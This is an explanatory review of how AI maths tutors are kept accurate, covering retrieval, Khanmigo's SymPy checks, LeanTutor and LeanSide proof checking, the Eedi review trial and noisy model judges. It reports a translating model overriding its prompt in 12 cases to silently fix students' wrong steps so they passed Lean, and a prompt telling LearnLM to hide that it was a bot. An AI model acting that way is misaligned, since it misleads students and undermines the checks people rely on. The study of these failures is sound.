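A keyword search can find a curriculum's exact terms, which an embedding may not distinguish from related ones. If a student asks about "specific heat capacity", for example, a passage about heat in general may look similar but lack the definition. Combining the methods worked best. Removing the check ended the refusals but lowered coverage. These figures measure how well the passages cover a topic, not whether the resulting questions are correct. All the refusal rates are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests the test was small.

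A developer can also narrow the tutor's search. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes CourseChat, a university tutor that searches only the materials for a chosen course or module. This keeps out passages from other courses that use the same word in a different sense, but a search limited to one module may miss earlier material that a student's question depends on.

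### When the answer is not in the material

When a student asks about something the textbook does not cover, the tutor can either decline or answer from what the model learned in training, which brings back the risk of hallucination.

Commercial products differ widely in how often they answer questions when the supplied documents don't contain the answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* deliberately includes such questions, and the share answered anyway ranged from 0% to 98% across products. Even when the search returned sources, about 2% of each retrieval system's answers were wrong, mostly because the model answered when the passages did not settle the question.

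A strict instruction to use only the passages prevents some of these errors, but it can also make a model decline questions it would answer correctly without them. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model with such an instruction was about six percentage points less accurate with retrieved passages than with none. It correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's football team when it had no passages, but replied that it did not have enough information when given passages that did not mention the team. Given only true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 trials.

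These were questions about well-known people and things, which a model can often answer from memory. A strict instruction would lose fewer correct answers on an obscure topic, where the model would probably have been wrong anyway. For a tutor, the choice also depends on whether the student can get help elsewhere. In the fifth cycle, Alimardani and Jane told SmartTest to use only the supplied content, and to send students to their human tutor if that content did not contain the answer. That works well in a classroom, but a student studying alone at night may have nobody to ask.

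The loose instruction in the mathematics experiment is a compromise, because it lets the model ignore an irrelevant passage and answer from its training. Students would then need to be told which replies come from the book, or they may trust an unsupported answer as much as a passage their teacher chose.

### Faulty keys and misread passages

Supplying an answer key helps only if the key is wrong less often than the model. If a tutor always follows a key that is wrong 2% of the time, the tutor will also be wrong 2% of the time. That would be a large improvement for GPT-4, which got 49% of its answers wrong in the Turkish trial, but it would double the error rate of a model that was wrong only 1% of the time on its own. The audit of physics benchmarks found such mistakes in answer keys.

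The material around a solution can be wrong too. In the Turkish trial's published example, the supplied tutor's prompt gives the student's topic as conditional propositions, a topic in logic, although the problem is about parallel lines. The mistake probably did little harm, since the problem and its solution were right. But a teacher who prepares dozens of prompts from a template could easily leave in the wrong solution in the same way.

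One safeguard is to have the model solve the problem before it sees the key, and to send any mismatch between the two answers to a teacher. A developer can also tell the model to point out passages that seem wrong. *RAGStress* (2026), a test in which models including Claude Opus 4.6 answer exam-style questions from corrupted documents, omits this instruction to measure what models do by default, so its results cannot show how much the instruction would help.

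A tutor can also give a valid link to a textbook passage but misinterpret the conditions in it, as *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* warns. Suppose a textbook explains that the probability of two independent events both happening is the product of their separate probabilities. A student asks for the chance of drawing two red balls from a bag of three red and two blue, without putting the first ball back. The tutor cites the passage and calculates 3/5 × 3/5 = 9/25. But the draws are not independent, so the correct answer is 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10. A student who follows the link will find the rule that the tutor used, even though it does not apply to this problem.

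Giving the model more of the book may not solve this. The same paper cites Liu and colleagues, who found that models often used information in the middle of a long input less than information elsewhere. A condition stated halfway through a chapter may therefore influence the model's answer less than the formula at the top.

### Agreement with the source and truth

Retrieval can make a tutor agree with a textbook even when the textbook is wrong. *Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval* (2025) uses a test called KnowShiftQA, which has 3,005 multiple-choice questions based on secondary-school textbooks in physics, chemistry, biology, geography and history. Facts in these textbooks were deliberately altered, and the surrounding text was kept consistent with each change. In one altered book, night-vision goggles detect ultraviolet light, when they actually detect infrared.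 The test counts the altered fact as the right answer, so a system with a perfect score would give students a false answer to every question.

Altering the source is a sensible way to test whether a system uses it, because a model that answers from memory will choose the real fact and be marked wrong. But a high score for agreement with the source cannot establish that a tutor is accurate, because the source itself may be wrong. Even without any tampering, a tutor that follows an old astronomy textbook could teach that Pluto is the ninth planet.

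Developers often use a set of metrics called RAGAS to measure how well a tutor's replies agree with its sources. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026), which describes a tutor for several university courses, uses RAGAS as its main measure for comparing retrieval across the courses. One of the metrics, confusingly named "faithfulness", checks a reply against the retrieved text without a reference answer, so a tutor could score well by repeating a mistake in the course notes. The metric also doesn't show how the model reached its answer, since a model could recall a fact from training and cite a passage that happens to agree with it.

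A tutor should follow the course's textbook on matters of convention. For example, some textbooks count 0 as a natural number and others start at 1, and a student who follows the wrong convention may lose marks. The tutor can follow the book without misleading anyone if it adds that other books differ. The shape of a planet's orbit and the product of two fractions are not matters of convention, so a tutor that agrees with a mistaken book about them is wrong.

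## Khanmigo and LeanTutor: checking steps with software

In mathematics, software can often use fixed rules to check whether each line of a student's work is valid, which an answer key does not show. Khanmigo, the tutoring chatbot that Khan Academy launched in 2023, uses a computer algebra system, a program that calculates with symbols as well as numbers. LeanTutor, a prototype from the University of California, Berkeley, uses a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. These programs rarely make mistakes, but they cannot interpret ordinary language, so a language model has to translate the student's work for them and then turn the result into a reply. The model can make errors in either step.

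### One message through Khanmigo

Khan Academy first gave Khanmigo a calculator, so that it no longer had to predict the results of arithmetic. DiCerbo, in *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates*, reports that staff also reviewed conversations by hand and found that Khanmigo was more accurate when it had human-written steps and solutions, and that it sometimes misread graphics. Khan Academy therefore gave it those solutions, along with text descriptions of the graphics.

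Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026), in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, describe what now happens to each message. Suppose a student working on a Khan Academy exercise types "(*x* + 3)² = *x*² + 9". A moderation step first screens the message for unsuitable content. Next comes the Math Agent, a language model that can run Python code in an isolated environment. The code can use SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. To check this line, it could subtract the right side from the left and expand the result:

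(*x* + 3)² − (*x*² + 9) = 6*x*.

A correct line would leave zero, so the student has made a mistake. The program then gives the Math Agent's result to the main model, which also has the problem and its correct answer, and the main model writes the reply.

This kind of check would have prevented some of the errors in the college algebra conversations, where models rejected correct steps because of their form. For example, SymPy simplifies √4 − 2 to 0.

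However, the model still has to choose the right check. The student in the earlier example went from *x*(*x* − 4) = 2(*x* − 4) to *x* = 2 and lost the solution *x* = 4. If the code only substitutes 2 into the original equation, both sides equal −4 and the step appears sound. If the code solves both lines, it finds two solutions to the first and one to the second, which exposes the mistake, although SymPy calculates correctly in both cases. Khan Academy's *Why We’re Deeply Invested in Making AI Better at Math Tutoring* acknowledges that Khanmigo has sometimes misjudged a student's work even when its own math was right.

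Some mathematics does not suit this method. *SymCode* (2025), which describes a system that solves problems by writing SymPy code, lists geometry proofs, induction and many counting arguments among the system's weak points. It also notes that nobody has formally verified SymPy, so it may occasionally be wrong.

Students can also use a feature called Tutor Me to work on their own problems, for which Khan Academy has no answer key. A model first sorts the request by type. If it is a mathematics problem with steps to work through, the reasoning model o3-mini writes a solution and hints for the tutor to consult. This solution is unverified and may be wrong, since o3-mini failed on about 6% of the physics problems in Bralin and Rebello's test.

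### What the live experiments changed

Khan Academy tests changes by randomly assigning conversations to the old or new version. It ran more than 40 such experiments in five months. Udeshi and colleagues report nine that affected at least one of their measures. None of the nine significantly changed the rate of mathematical errors, including the three that tested a different model.

The table gives relative changes, and a dash means the paper lists no significant change. "Next problem right" counts only problems that students attempted without further help from Khanmigo. "Cognitive engagement" is a model judge's rating of whether students reason for themselves or just ask for the answer.

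| Change tested | Answers given away | Cognitive engagement | Next problem right | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter output from the Math Agent | – | – | – | −32.7% (full reply) |
| No Math Agent outside mathematics courses | – | – | – | −6.1% (full reply) |
| Narrower guidance from the Math Agent | −85.5% | −18.1% | – | −7.9% (first word) |
| Tutor told how well the student has mastered the skill | −55.2% | – | – | – |
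| Tutor told about mastery of earlier skills | – | – | +2.7% | – |
| Tutor told about recent attempts | – | – | +3.4% | – |
| Main model: GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | −96.7% | – | – | – |
| Math Agent: GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 | – | +19.3% | +3.4% | – |
| Tutor Me sorter: GPT-4.1 to GPT-4.1-mini | – | +11.8% | – | −14.4% (first word) |

Udeshi and colleagues list a significant gain from telling the tutor about recent attempts, but the margin of error is 3.8 points, so the true effect could be zero.

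Khan Academy shortened the Math Agent's output by adding a line to its prompt asking for fewer than 50 words in total. In its own account of the tests, Khan Academy reports that this saved three seconds per reply over 352,000 threads and that mathematical accuracy "held steady". It reports that accuracy also held steady when it tested a faster model in the Math Agent on 1.35 million threads. Khan Academy does not give the error rate in either account.

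These results suggest that Khan Academy could make the check faster without a noticeable loss of accuracy. They do not show how many errors the check prevents, because no reported experiment removed it from mathematics courses; the closest one removed it from other subjects. Khan Academy considered using a small model to detect mathematics in each conversation, but chose the simpler rule of running the check only in mathematics courses. Science courses do not count as mathematics, so a student who makes an algebra mistake in a physics exercise no longer gets the check.

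Narrowing the Math Agent's guidance had mixed effects. The agent had been writing long advice for the main model, and Udeshi and colleagues think this made the tutor less likely to follow its other instructions, including the one not to reveal answers. They changed the prompt so that the agent concentrated on the student's steps and on keeping the tutor's mathematics correct. The tutor then gave away far fewer answers, but students' scores for cognitive engagement fell. After reading conversations, the researchers think that students who no longer got the answer kept asking for it, which the judge rates as passive. The lower score may therefore not mean that students were thinking less. How often students got the next problem right did not change significantly.

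Udeshi and colleagues found that students soon discover new ways to coax out answers, so each improvement loses some of its effect after launch.

It is less clear whether this engineering helps students learn. *One Click Away* (2026) reports a two-year randomized trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where students used Khan Academy with Khanmigo during remedial mathematics sessions. Achievement rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, a small gain that reflects the practice and the tutor together. Even an accurate tutor can hardly help students who don't want to talk to it, and Barshay (2026), in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, writes that access to Khanmigo added nothing beyond Khan Academy practice alone.

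### Counting errors with an unreliable judge

Khan Academy cannot have people read millions of conversations, so it uses a model judge to check them for mathematical errors. The judge flags a message if the tutor states invalid mathematics, rejects a student's valid work or accepts invalid work. When Udeshi and colleagues compared its labels with human experts' labels, it had missed 41% of the faulty cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones. They call this acceptable and plan to improve the judge with more labelled data.

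A false alarm rate of 5% sounds low, but most messages are sound, so false alarms can outnumber real errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If θ is the true error rate, the judge flags 59% of the faulty messages and 5% of the rest:

share flagged = 0.59 × θ + 0.05 × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

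θ = (share flagged − 0.05) / (0.59 − 0.05).

Suppose the judge flags 8% of messages. The true rate is then 0.03/0.54, or about 5.6%. Out of 1,000 messages, about 56 are faulty, and the judge catches 33 and misses 23. It also flags 47 of the 944 sound messages. A developer who read only the 80 flagged messages would therefore find nothing wrong with 47 (59%) of them.

In this example, the judge makes the tutor look worse than it is. A judge can also make a tutor look better than it is, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows for harmful content online. False alarms outnumber missed errors when errors are rare, and the reverse is true when errors are common. With Khan Academy's figures, the two are equal in number at a true error rate of about 10.9%.

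Udeshi and colleagues correct their results for the judge's mistakes, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this correction becomes unstable when a judge flags faulty cases only slightly more often than sound ones. The correction is also sensitive to rounding. A false alarm rate printed as 5% could be anywhere from 4.5% to 5.5%, which would put the true error rate in the example anywhere from 6.4% down to 4.7%.

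The correction can also mislead when comparing models, because it assumes that the judge is equally good at catching both models' errors. Suppose a new model makes as many errors as the old one, but they are subtler and the judge catches only 40% of them. The share flagged falls from 8% to 6.9%, and the correction, which still assumes the judge catches 59%, gives an error rate of 3.6% instead of 5.6%. The new model would then appear to make about a third fewer errors.

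The judge classifies individual messages, but Khan Academy measures the share of threads with at least one error, among threads that contain any mathematics. If a thread has ten sound messages and the judge has an independent 5% chance of flagging each one, it has about a 40% chance of flagging at least one. Correcting the share for the judge's mistakes therefore requires error rates measured on whole threads, and the paper gives only one pair of rates.

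Judge error may also explain why Khan Academy reports a 50% fall in given-away answers on its blog but 85.5% in its paper, for what appears to be the same experiment with narrower guidance. The judge for given-away answers misses 29% of cases and wrongly flags 3%. If the tutor had actually given away the answer 6.2% of the time at first, the judge would have flagged 7.2%. A true fall of 85.5% would reduce the flags only by half, to 3.6%, because most of the remaining flags would be false alarms. Khan Academy doesn't confirm or rule out this explanation in either account.

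The same effect makes improvements in accuracy hard to detect. In the example, halving the true error rate from 5.6% to 2.8% would lower the share of flagged messages only from 8% to 6.5%. Finding no significant change in Khanmigo's mathematical errors is therefore weaker evidence that the error rate stayed the same than it would be with a more accurate judge.

### Translating a proof into Lean

SymPy can compare two expressions, but a proof also depends on assumptions, cases and the order of the argument. Lean, a proof assistant, checks all of these. Its small core program accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions, the assumptions and what the user has already proved. Learning to write in Lean takes a long time, so *LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to translate students' ordinary sentences into Lean.

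They tested the idea on basic facts about natural numbers, such as *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*. A student can prove this by induction, first showing that it holds when *b* is 0. The student then assumes that *a* + *d* = *d* + *a* for some number *d* and shows that the equation also holds for *d* + 1.

LeanTutor works in three stages:

1. A model translates one sentence of the proof into one Lean instruction, and Lean runs it after the earlier ones. If the only complaint is that the proof is unfinished, LeanTutor accepts the step and translates the next sentence. Any other error message counts as a mistake by the student, and the translation stops.
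2. A model proposes 12 possible next steps. Lean discards those that fail, and the program discards those that go round in circles or use theorems the student has not reached yet. The search continues, up to eight steps deep, until it finds a complete proof.
3. A model receives the translated proof, Lean's error message and the next step from the search. It writes a description of the mistake, a guiding question and an explicit next step.

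In one of the test proofs, the student simplifies both sides correctly but never uses the assumption about *d*. This leaves the number after *a* + *d* on one side and the number after *d* + *a* on the other, and the student declares them equal. A person skimming the proof might accept this, but Lean rejects it because the two expressions are not yet the same.

Patel and colleagues built PeanoBench, a collection of 371 proofs, and measured how often the translation matched the meaning of the original. They made the incorrect proofs by deleting a step near the end of correct ones. The translation of a correct proof counted as a success only if every step was translated correctly. The translation of an incorrect proof counted if every step before the mistake was translated correctly and the mistake caused an error in Lean.

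| Translation by GPT-4o mini | Single steps | Correct proofs | Incorrect proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 32.9% | 6.7% | 14.4% |
| Step by step, with a teacher's proof | 56.8% | 18.0% | 30.1% |
| Whole proof at once, with a teacher's proof | 51.8% | 26.7% | 21.9% |

These rates are far too low for a classroom. But the translator, GPT-4o mini, was a small, cheap model even in 2024, and the experiments cost less than $4 in total, so the rates don't measure how well the design could work with a stronger translator.

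The teacher's proof helped the model a great deal, but it also led the model to depart from what the student wrote. In 51% of wrong translations, the model had copied an instruction from the teacher's proof. When the right instruction did not appear there, the model found it only 32% of the time. The check would therefore have been least reliable for a student with an original method. Similarly, tutors given an expert's solution rejected valid alternative steps in logic.

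To test the feedback, Patel and colleagues chose 21 incorrect proofs that LeanTutor had translated successfully. Two graduate students divided the proofs between them and rated replies from LeanTutor and from the same model without Lean on a scale from 1 to 5. LeanTutor scored higher for the accuracy of its questions (3.7 against 3.1) and its next steps (3.7 against 2.8). Both scored 3.4 for identifying the mistake. The test left out every failed translation, so the full system would have done worse.

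### From prototype to classroom

The Berkeley group has since built a successor with better models and used it in an advanced linear algebra course. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) analysed 23 sessions in which students wrote 137 proofs and revised them after feedback. The system translates each step into Lean, checks it and shows the student a plain-language version of what it checked. Experts compared the results with the students' own work.

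| | Correct steps | Incorrect steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,038 | 117 |
| Translation changed the meaning | 18 (2%) | 22 (19%) |
| Faithful translation, wrong verdict | 40 of 1,020 (4%) | 1 of 95 (1%) |

When the translation was faithful, the system accepted only one mistake. It had not checked that step because it had classified it as a repetition of something already known.

The weak point is the 19% of incorrect steps whose meaning changed in translation. Suppose a student forgets to transpose a matrix (swap its rows and columns) and multiplies two matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean cannot express that product, so the translating model keeps trying until its output is valid Lean, and adds the missing transpose along the way. Lean then checks the corrected step, and the student sees a green mark beside a line that is wrong. The prompt forbids the model from making such corrections,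 but it made them in 12 cases.

LeanSide's main protection is showing students the translation. They have to click "this is what I meant" for every step before they submit. In 11 revisions, students found their own mistake because the displayed version differed from what they had written. But they tended to look first at the steps with error messages, and in three cases they missed a false translation and made an unproductive revision.

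Of 56 fully correct proofs, the system marked 11 (20%) as containing an error and four (7%) as incomplete. To keep replies fast, Guo and colleagues used quick models supported by a library of small theorems on the expected solution paths. An unusual but valid step could therefore fail because the library lacked the theorems needed to prove it. Also, when students left out details that mathematicians take for granted, such as the dimensions of a matrix, the model sometimes treated the matrix as an ordinary number.

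Students recognised 99% of the inaccurate feedback as inaccurate, often because a single step is easier to judge than a whole proof. But they were computer scientists and engineers in an advanced course, and the researchers asked them about the accuracy of every message, so beginners working alone would probably do worse. About three-fifths of the revisions led to progress, but the study had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how many would have done so with an ordinary chatbot.

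### What a passed check leaves open

Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement, so LeanTutor's feedback to students can still be wrong. In LeanTutor's own example, a student had to prove that every natural number except 0 comes after some other natural number, but left out the case of 0. The system had the formal proof and Lean's error message, yet it told the student that they were "incorrectly inducting on the variable", which was not the problem. The rater gave this explanation 1 out of 5 for accuracy.

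LeanSide had similar trouble at a higher level. Only 61 of its 97 error messages about single steps (63%) explained what was wrong as a human helper would. Lean breaks a step into much smaller pieces than a student does, and its error message may concern a piece the student never thought about. Guo and colleagues expect stronger models to reduce false alarms but not to solve this problem. They suggest adding counterexamples, or having a language model write a higher-level explanation and checking it formally before students see it.

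A step can also pass for the wrong reason. One student saw from comments in the Lean code that a verified step was true only because the equation reduced to 0 = 0, which had nothing to do with the intended argument. In another case, the program had justified a step with the final conclusion. A valid proof also doesn't show how a model found it. Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 would pass any check of its arithmetic, but the model had used a different method.

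Good teaching involves more than checking whether a proof is valid. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* points out that a proof assistant does not credit a promising idea in a flawed proof or criticize a valid proof for being needlessly complicated. In some exercises, stating the problem formally is much of the work the student is meant to do.

Formal checks extend to some fields outside mathematics. Guo and colleagues cite research on tax, law and medicine, where parts of the reasoning follow written rules. For example, if a tax rule applies to incomes above a certain amount, a program can check whether a stated result follows from the income a person reported, but not whether the person reported it truthfully.

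History and literature have few rules of this kind. A program can check a date against a reference work or a quotation against the text of a novel. But historians who agree on every date may still disagree about why the Roman Republic fell, and they settle such questions, if at all, by weighing evidence. They share no axioms from which a program could derive which causes mattered most. Someone could write one historian's assumptions in a formal language and check what follows from them, but other historians could still dispute the assumptions. Similarly, a tutor has to judge a student's claim that a novel's narrator is unreliable by reading the passages the student cites.

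## The Eedi trial: a human tutor approves every message

A teacher can judge things that checking software cannot, such as whether a reply fits what the pupil meant, so one safeguard is to have a teacher approve each message before the pupil sees it. Google and Eedi, a British company with an online mathematics platform, tried this in 2025 with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. They report in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* that pupils did at least as well as with a human tutor alone. They also report factual errors in only five of the model's 3,617 drafts, but this count leaves out any errors that the tutors approved.

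### How a session worked

The pupils, aged 13 to 15, used Eedi in mathematics lessons for an hour a week. Each question had one right answer and three wrong ones, and Eedi had linked each wrong answer to a common misconception. A pupil who got the first question in a unit wrong received help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to receive prewritten hints about their mistakes and 74 to chat with a tutor. Each time a pupil in the chat group needed help, the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and a human tutor supervising LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash trained for teaching.

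The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, worked in both kinds of session. When LearnLM drafted a message, the tutor approved, edited or replaced it, and had to be satisfied with the result before sending it.

LearnLM's prompt contained the question and the pupil's wrong answer, and explained both the misconception behind it and the right answer. In the published example, a pupil must evaluate 2*r*² − 4*r* when *r* = −2, and the prompt includes the working that leads to 16. LearnLM therefore had little mathematics to do. Its task was to help the pupil find the mistake by asking short questions, without giving the answer away.

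Pupils did not know which kind of session they were in. The screen looked the same in both, and the prompt gave LearnLM a human name and instructed it not to reveal that it was a bot. The consent process had, however, warned pupils that tutors might use AI. Hiding the type of session kept pupils' opinions of AI from affecting the comparison, but the trial therefore can't show how pupils treat a tutor they know to be a program. One of the example replies in the prompt reminds rude pupils that they are speaking to a real person, which would be false if no human were supervising.

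### What the pupils learned

The table gives estimated success rates after each kind of help, adjusted for how well pupils had done before the trial. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value under the researchers' statistical model.

| Outcome | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | LearnLM and tutor | Difference between the tutoring groups, in points |
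|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question right on the second try | 65.4% (63.8 to 66.9) | 91.2% (88.5 to 93.6) | 93.0% (90.4 to 95.3) | +1.8 (−1.7 to +5.4) |
| Any further answer in the unit right | 86.8% (85.7 to 88.0) | 94.9% (92.6 to 96.8) | 95.4% (93.1 to 97.1) | +0.4 (−2.5 to +3.3) |
| First question on the next topic right | 56.2% (54.2 to 58.2) | 60.7% (55.8 to 65.4) | 66.2% (61.1 to 71.2) | +5.5 (−1.4 to +12.4) |

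Performance on the next topic is the best test of learning, because pupils had to answer a new question without help. LearnLM's 5.5-point advantage on this measure is promising, but its interval includes zero. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM had any advantage.

Even that may be slightly too confident. The comparison uses 704 sessions from at most 74 pupils, and sessions with the same pupil are not independent. The published method adjusts for each pupil's earlier performance but describes no other allowance for repeated sessions. The comparison also includes only sessions after which the pupil started the next topic on the same day, which were 70% of LearnLM sessions and 75% of human ones. Chance could explain that gap, but if slower pupils ran out of time more often with LearnLM, the remaining pupils would make LearnLM look better than it was.

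The comparison with hints has a different weakness. If a pupil cancelled a chat before the first message arrived, the platform showed a hint instead, and the researchers counted the case as a hint. Impatient pupils may therefore have lowered the scores for hints.

Eedi's press release says the AI doubled the human tutor's effect on the next topic. The gains over a hint were about 10 points for the AI and 4.5 for the human tutor, but the intervals, 4.6 to 15.4 and −0.7 to 9.7, are too wide to support that claim. The release also quotes the company's chief executive calling the research "the first definitive proof" that AI can safely match one-to-one teaching. Eedi's *Launched*, which announced a second trial in 2026, more cautiously calls the findings "signposts, not conclusions".

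In Eedi's *AI in Education #7*, Bibi Groot, who co-led the research, suggests that LearnLM did better because it asked pupils to reflect on their own reasoning, while the human tutors tended to identify a misconception and fix it quickly. The trial did not test this explanation separately, and human tutors given the same instructions as LearnLM might have done equally well. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had learned from LearnLM's drafts. If they used those ideas when working alone, the trial would understate LearnLM's advantage.

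### Five errors in 3,617 drafts

The researchers published all five drafts that they counted as factually wrong.

| Error in the draft | Tutor's correction | Researchers' label |
|---|---|---|
| The pupil's answer for the highest common factor of 6 and 9 appears as 2 | 3 | Mathematical error |
| The Chinese word for "triangle" appears in an English sentence | Word deleted | Language error |
| A question asks for "three numbers" | "Two numbers" | Hallucination |
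| The pupil's choice, option D, appears as "Certain" | "Impossible" | Hallucination |
| The pupil's new choice, option C, appears as 0.3 in a question about snow | 0.5, with a new follow-up question | Hallucination |

At least three of the drafts misstate the pupil's answer, and none contains a false rule. The misstatements are context errors, and the answer key in the prompt did not prevent them. Eedi attributes most of the errors to misread images. In the first case, the correction implies that the pupil had correctly answered 3, but the draft attributed a wrong answer to them. A pupil may notice a misquoted answer more easily than a false rule, but a hesitant pupil could still conclude that 3 was wrong.

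Five errors in 3,617 drafts is a rate of 0.14%, but the researchers looked for errors only in the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. Any error in the other 2,691, which tutors approved unchanged, would have reached the pupil without being counted. Eedi's press release nevertheless describes "a full audit of all AI-generated messages".

The 0.14% is therefore the rate of errors that tutors caught and the audit then classed as factual. If 1% of the approved drafts were also wrong, that would add 27 errors and bring the total rate to about 0.9%. There is no evidence that so many were wrong, but the audit cannot rule it out. If reviewers had also read 300 randomly chosen approved drafts and found no errors, they could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of approved drafts were wrong.

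The count also depends on what qualifies as an error. Tutors made 33.6% of their edits, or about 311, to improve factual or contextual clarity, but the audit classed only five drafts as factually wrong. Many of the others were probably unclear rather than wrong. In one, LearnLM asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant on a graph, and the tutor changed the question to how many students were in the class. Counting all 311 as errors would raise the rate to 8.6%, which is surely too high for factual errors, but some of those drafts might have confused a pupil.

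The approval rate needs similar care. The researchers report that tutors approved 76.4% of drafts with no changes or a change of one or two characters, which was nearly always a deleted or altered emoji. But changing the highest common factor from 2 to 3 is also a one-character edit, so at least one of the five errors is among the drafts counted as approved. (The press release gives the approval rate as 82.3%, which does not match the paper.)

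### Why the results don't show how LearnLM does alone

No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work*, a largely favourable commentary from a British assessment company, notes that the supervisors removed the errors, so the learning results don't include any harm those errors might have done. Using the 0.14% error rate, it estimates that a pupil who exchanged 50 messages with such a tutor in each of five lessons a week would meet about 12 errors in a 35-week school year. The estimate would be higher if the approved drafts also contained errors. The commentary adds that the trial did not report an error rate for human tutors, so we cannot tell whether LearnLM made more mistakes than they did.

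Correcting an error also helps prevent later ones. LearnLM wrote each draft from the conversation so far, including the tutor's corrections. After a tutor changed 0.3 to 0.5 in the question about snow, the next draft could start from the right number. Without a supervisor, LearnLM might have repeated 0.3 or built its next question on it. The error rate therefore comes from conversations that tutors corrected, and it may not hold when nobody corrects the drafts.

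Few sessions can have consisted entirely of unedited LearnLM messages. A typical session had about eight turns. If each turn held one draft and tutors changed 25.6% of drafts, with each edit independent of the others, about 91% of sessions would contain at least one change. Edits probably clustered in difficult sessions, so the true share is likely lower, but still substantial.

Most of these changes were unrelated to factual accuracy. The most common reason, behind 44.3% of edits, was the pace of the conversation. LearnLM often kept asking pupils to explain an answer after they had got it right and wanted to move on. One tutor said that pupils got frustrated and "lost complete interest in the question", so the tutor had to override the draft. A further 19.5% of edits adjusted the tone or persona.

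The trial compared teachers working alone with teachers who had LearnLM's help, so Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* goes too far in taking the results to suggest that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own". Testing that fairly would require a group of pupils who received LearnLM's drafts unchanged.

Other studies comparing AI tutors with human ones have reached different conclusions. *StudentBench* (2026) measured the progress of 2,383 people on questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, and found AI tutoring statistically equivalent to expert human tutoring. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (1 December 2026) describes AI mathematics teaching as largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Neither result shows how LearnLM would do with 13-year-olds on Eedi.

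### The larger follow-up

Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (April 2026) is the public registration of a larger trial, planned for about 1,200 pupils in Years 8 to 10 at ten UK schools.

| Pupils planned | Help after a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 225 | Prewritten material and practice |
| 375 | AI drafts based on the question, the answer and the misconception, with a tutor's review |
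| 375 | The same, with the pupil's past results, earlier misconceptions and place in the curriculum added |
| 225 | A human tutor without AI |

Each pupil stays in one group for a school term, so the researchers can measure effects that build up over time. The main outcome is the score on STAR Maths, a standardised test that pupils take before and after. Eedi says the trial had 1,525 pupils when it began. A tutor still reviews every AI message, so this trial will not show how well the model tutors alone either.

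The trial may also miss modest effects. According to its registration, it has a 58.6% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two AI groups. The yearly gain in the Tennessee trial of Khan Academy with Khanmigo was smaller than that. One term may be too short to show an effect. In an earlier trial of its platform without AI tutoring, Eedi found no clear effect after six months but a gain of 0.17 standard deviations after twelve.

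Eedi first promised results for summer 2026 and later for September, but it does not appear to have published any by early December. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes a further trial of Eedi, with about 5,900 pupils in 236 classes during the 2026–27 school year. According to its registration, the trial runs until June 2027 and tests a whole package, including emails with teaching tips, so even a clear gain would be hard to credit to the AI tutor.

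### What review costs

A supervisor's time costs far more than the model. After the 2025 trial, the researchers ran an informal simulation in which six tutors taught while six others played pupils and opened a new session every minute. Sessions took longer with LearnLM's drafts, but each tutor could handle more sessions at once.

| | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a session | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
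| Sessions at once | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Sessions per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Cost per session | £0.997 | £0.861 |

The saving is only 13.6% because, by the researchers' estimate, less than half a penny of the £0.861 pays for the model, and the rest pays for the tutor who reviews every message, at £35.29 an hour. In *StudentBench*, one unreviewed AI tutor cost $0.0052 for each percentage point that learners gained, compared with $4.81 for human tutors. A school with a fixed budget could therefore give many more pupils an unreviewed tutor, which is a serious argument against checking every message if errors are as rare and mild as the five in the audit.

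The simulation probably overstates what a tutor could sustain. Each run ended when the tutor pressed a "HELP" button or left a pupil waiting for more than a minute, so 3.5 sessions was the load at which tutors could no longer cope. The researchers did not report how accurately the tutors reviewed drafts at that load.

### Whether reviewers stay alert

The 2025 trial did not measure fatigue either, but its figures show how demanding the job could become. At 41 sessions an hour and eight drafts a session, a tutor would have to review about 330 drafts an hour, or one every 11 seconds. In that time the tutor would have to read what the pupil wrote, check the draft and, in a quarter of cases, edit it. At the audited error rate, a factual error would appear about once every two hours.

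The trial was much less demanding, with an average of 213 drafts per tutor over seven weeks. Tutors caught only five factual errors, so at least 12 of the 17 caught none and had little reason to expect a mistake in the next draft. Tutors' average comfort with AI tools rose from 3.4 to 3.9 out of 5 during the trial, and one reported being disappointed when a session came without AI suggestions. Their growing comfort may reflect well-earned trust, or it may have led them to read less carefully.

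The two reviewers in the college algebra study disagreed even though they were reading finished conversations. A tutor who is talking to three pupils at once is unlikely to judge messages more reliably.

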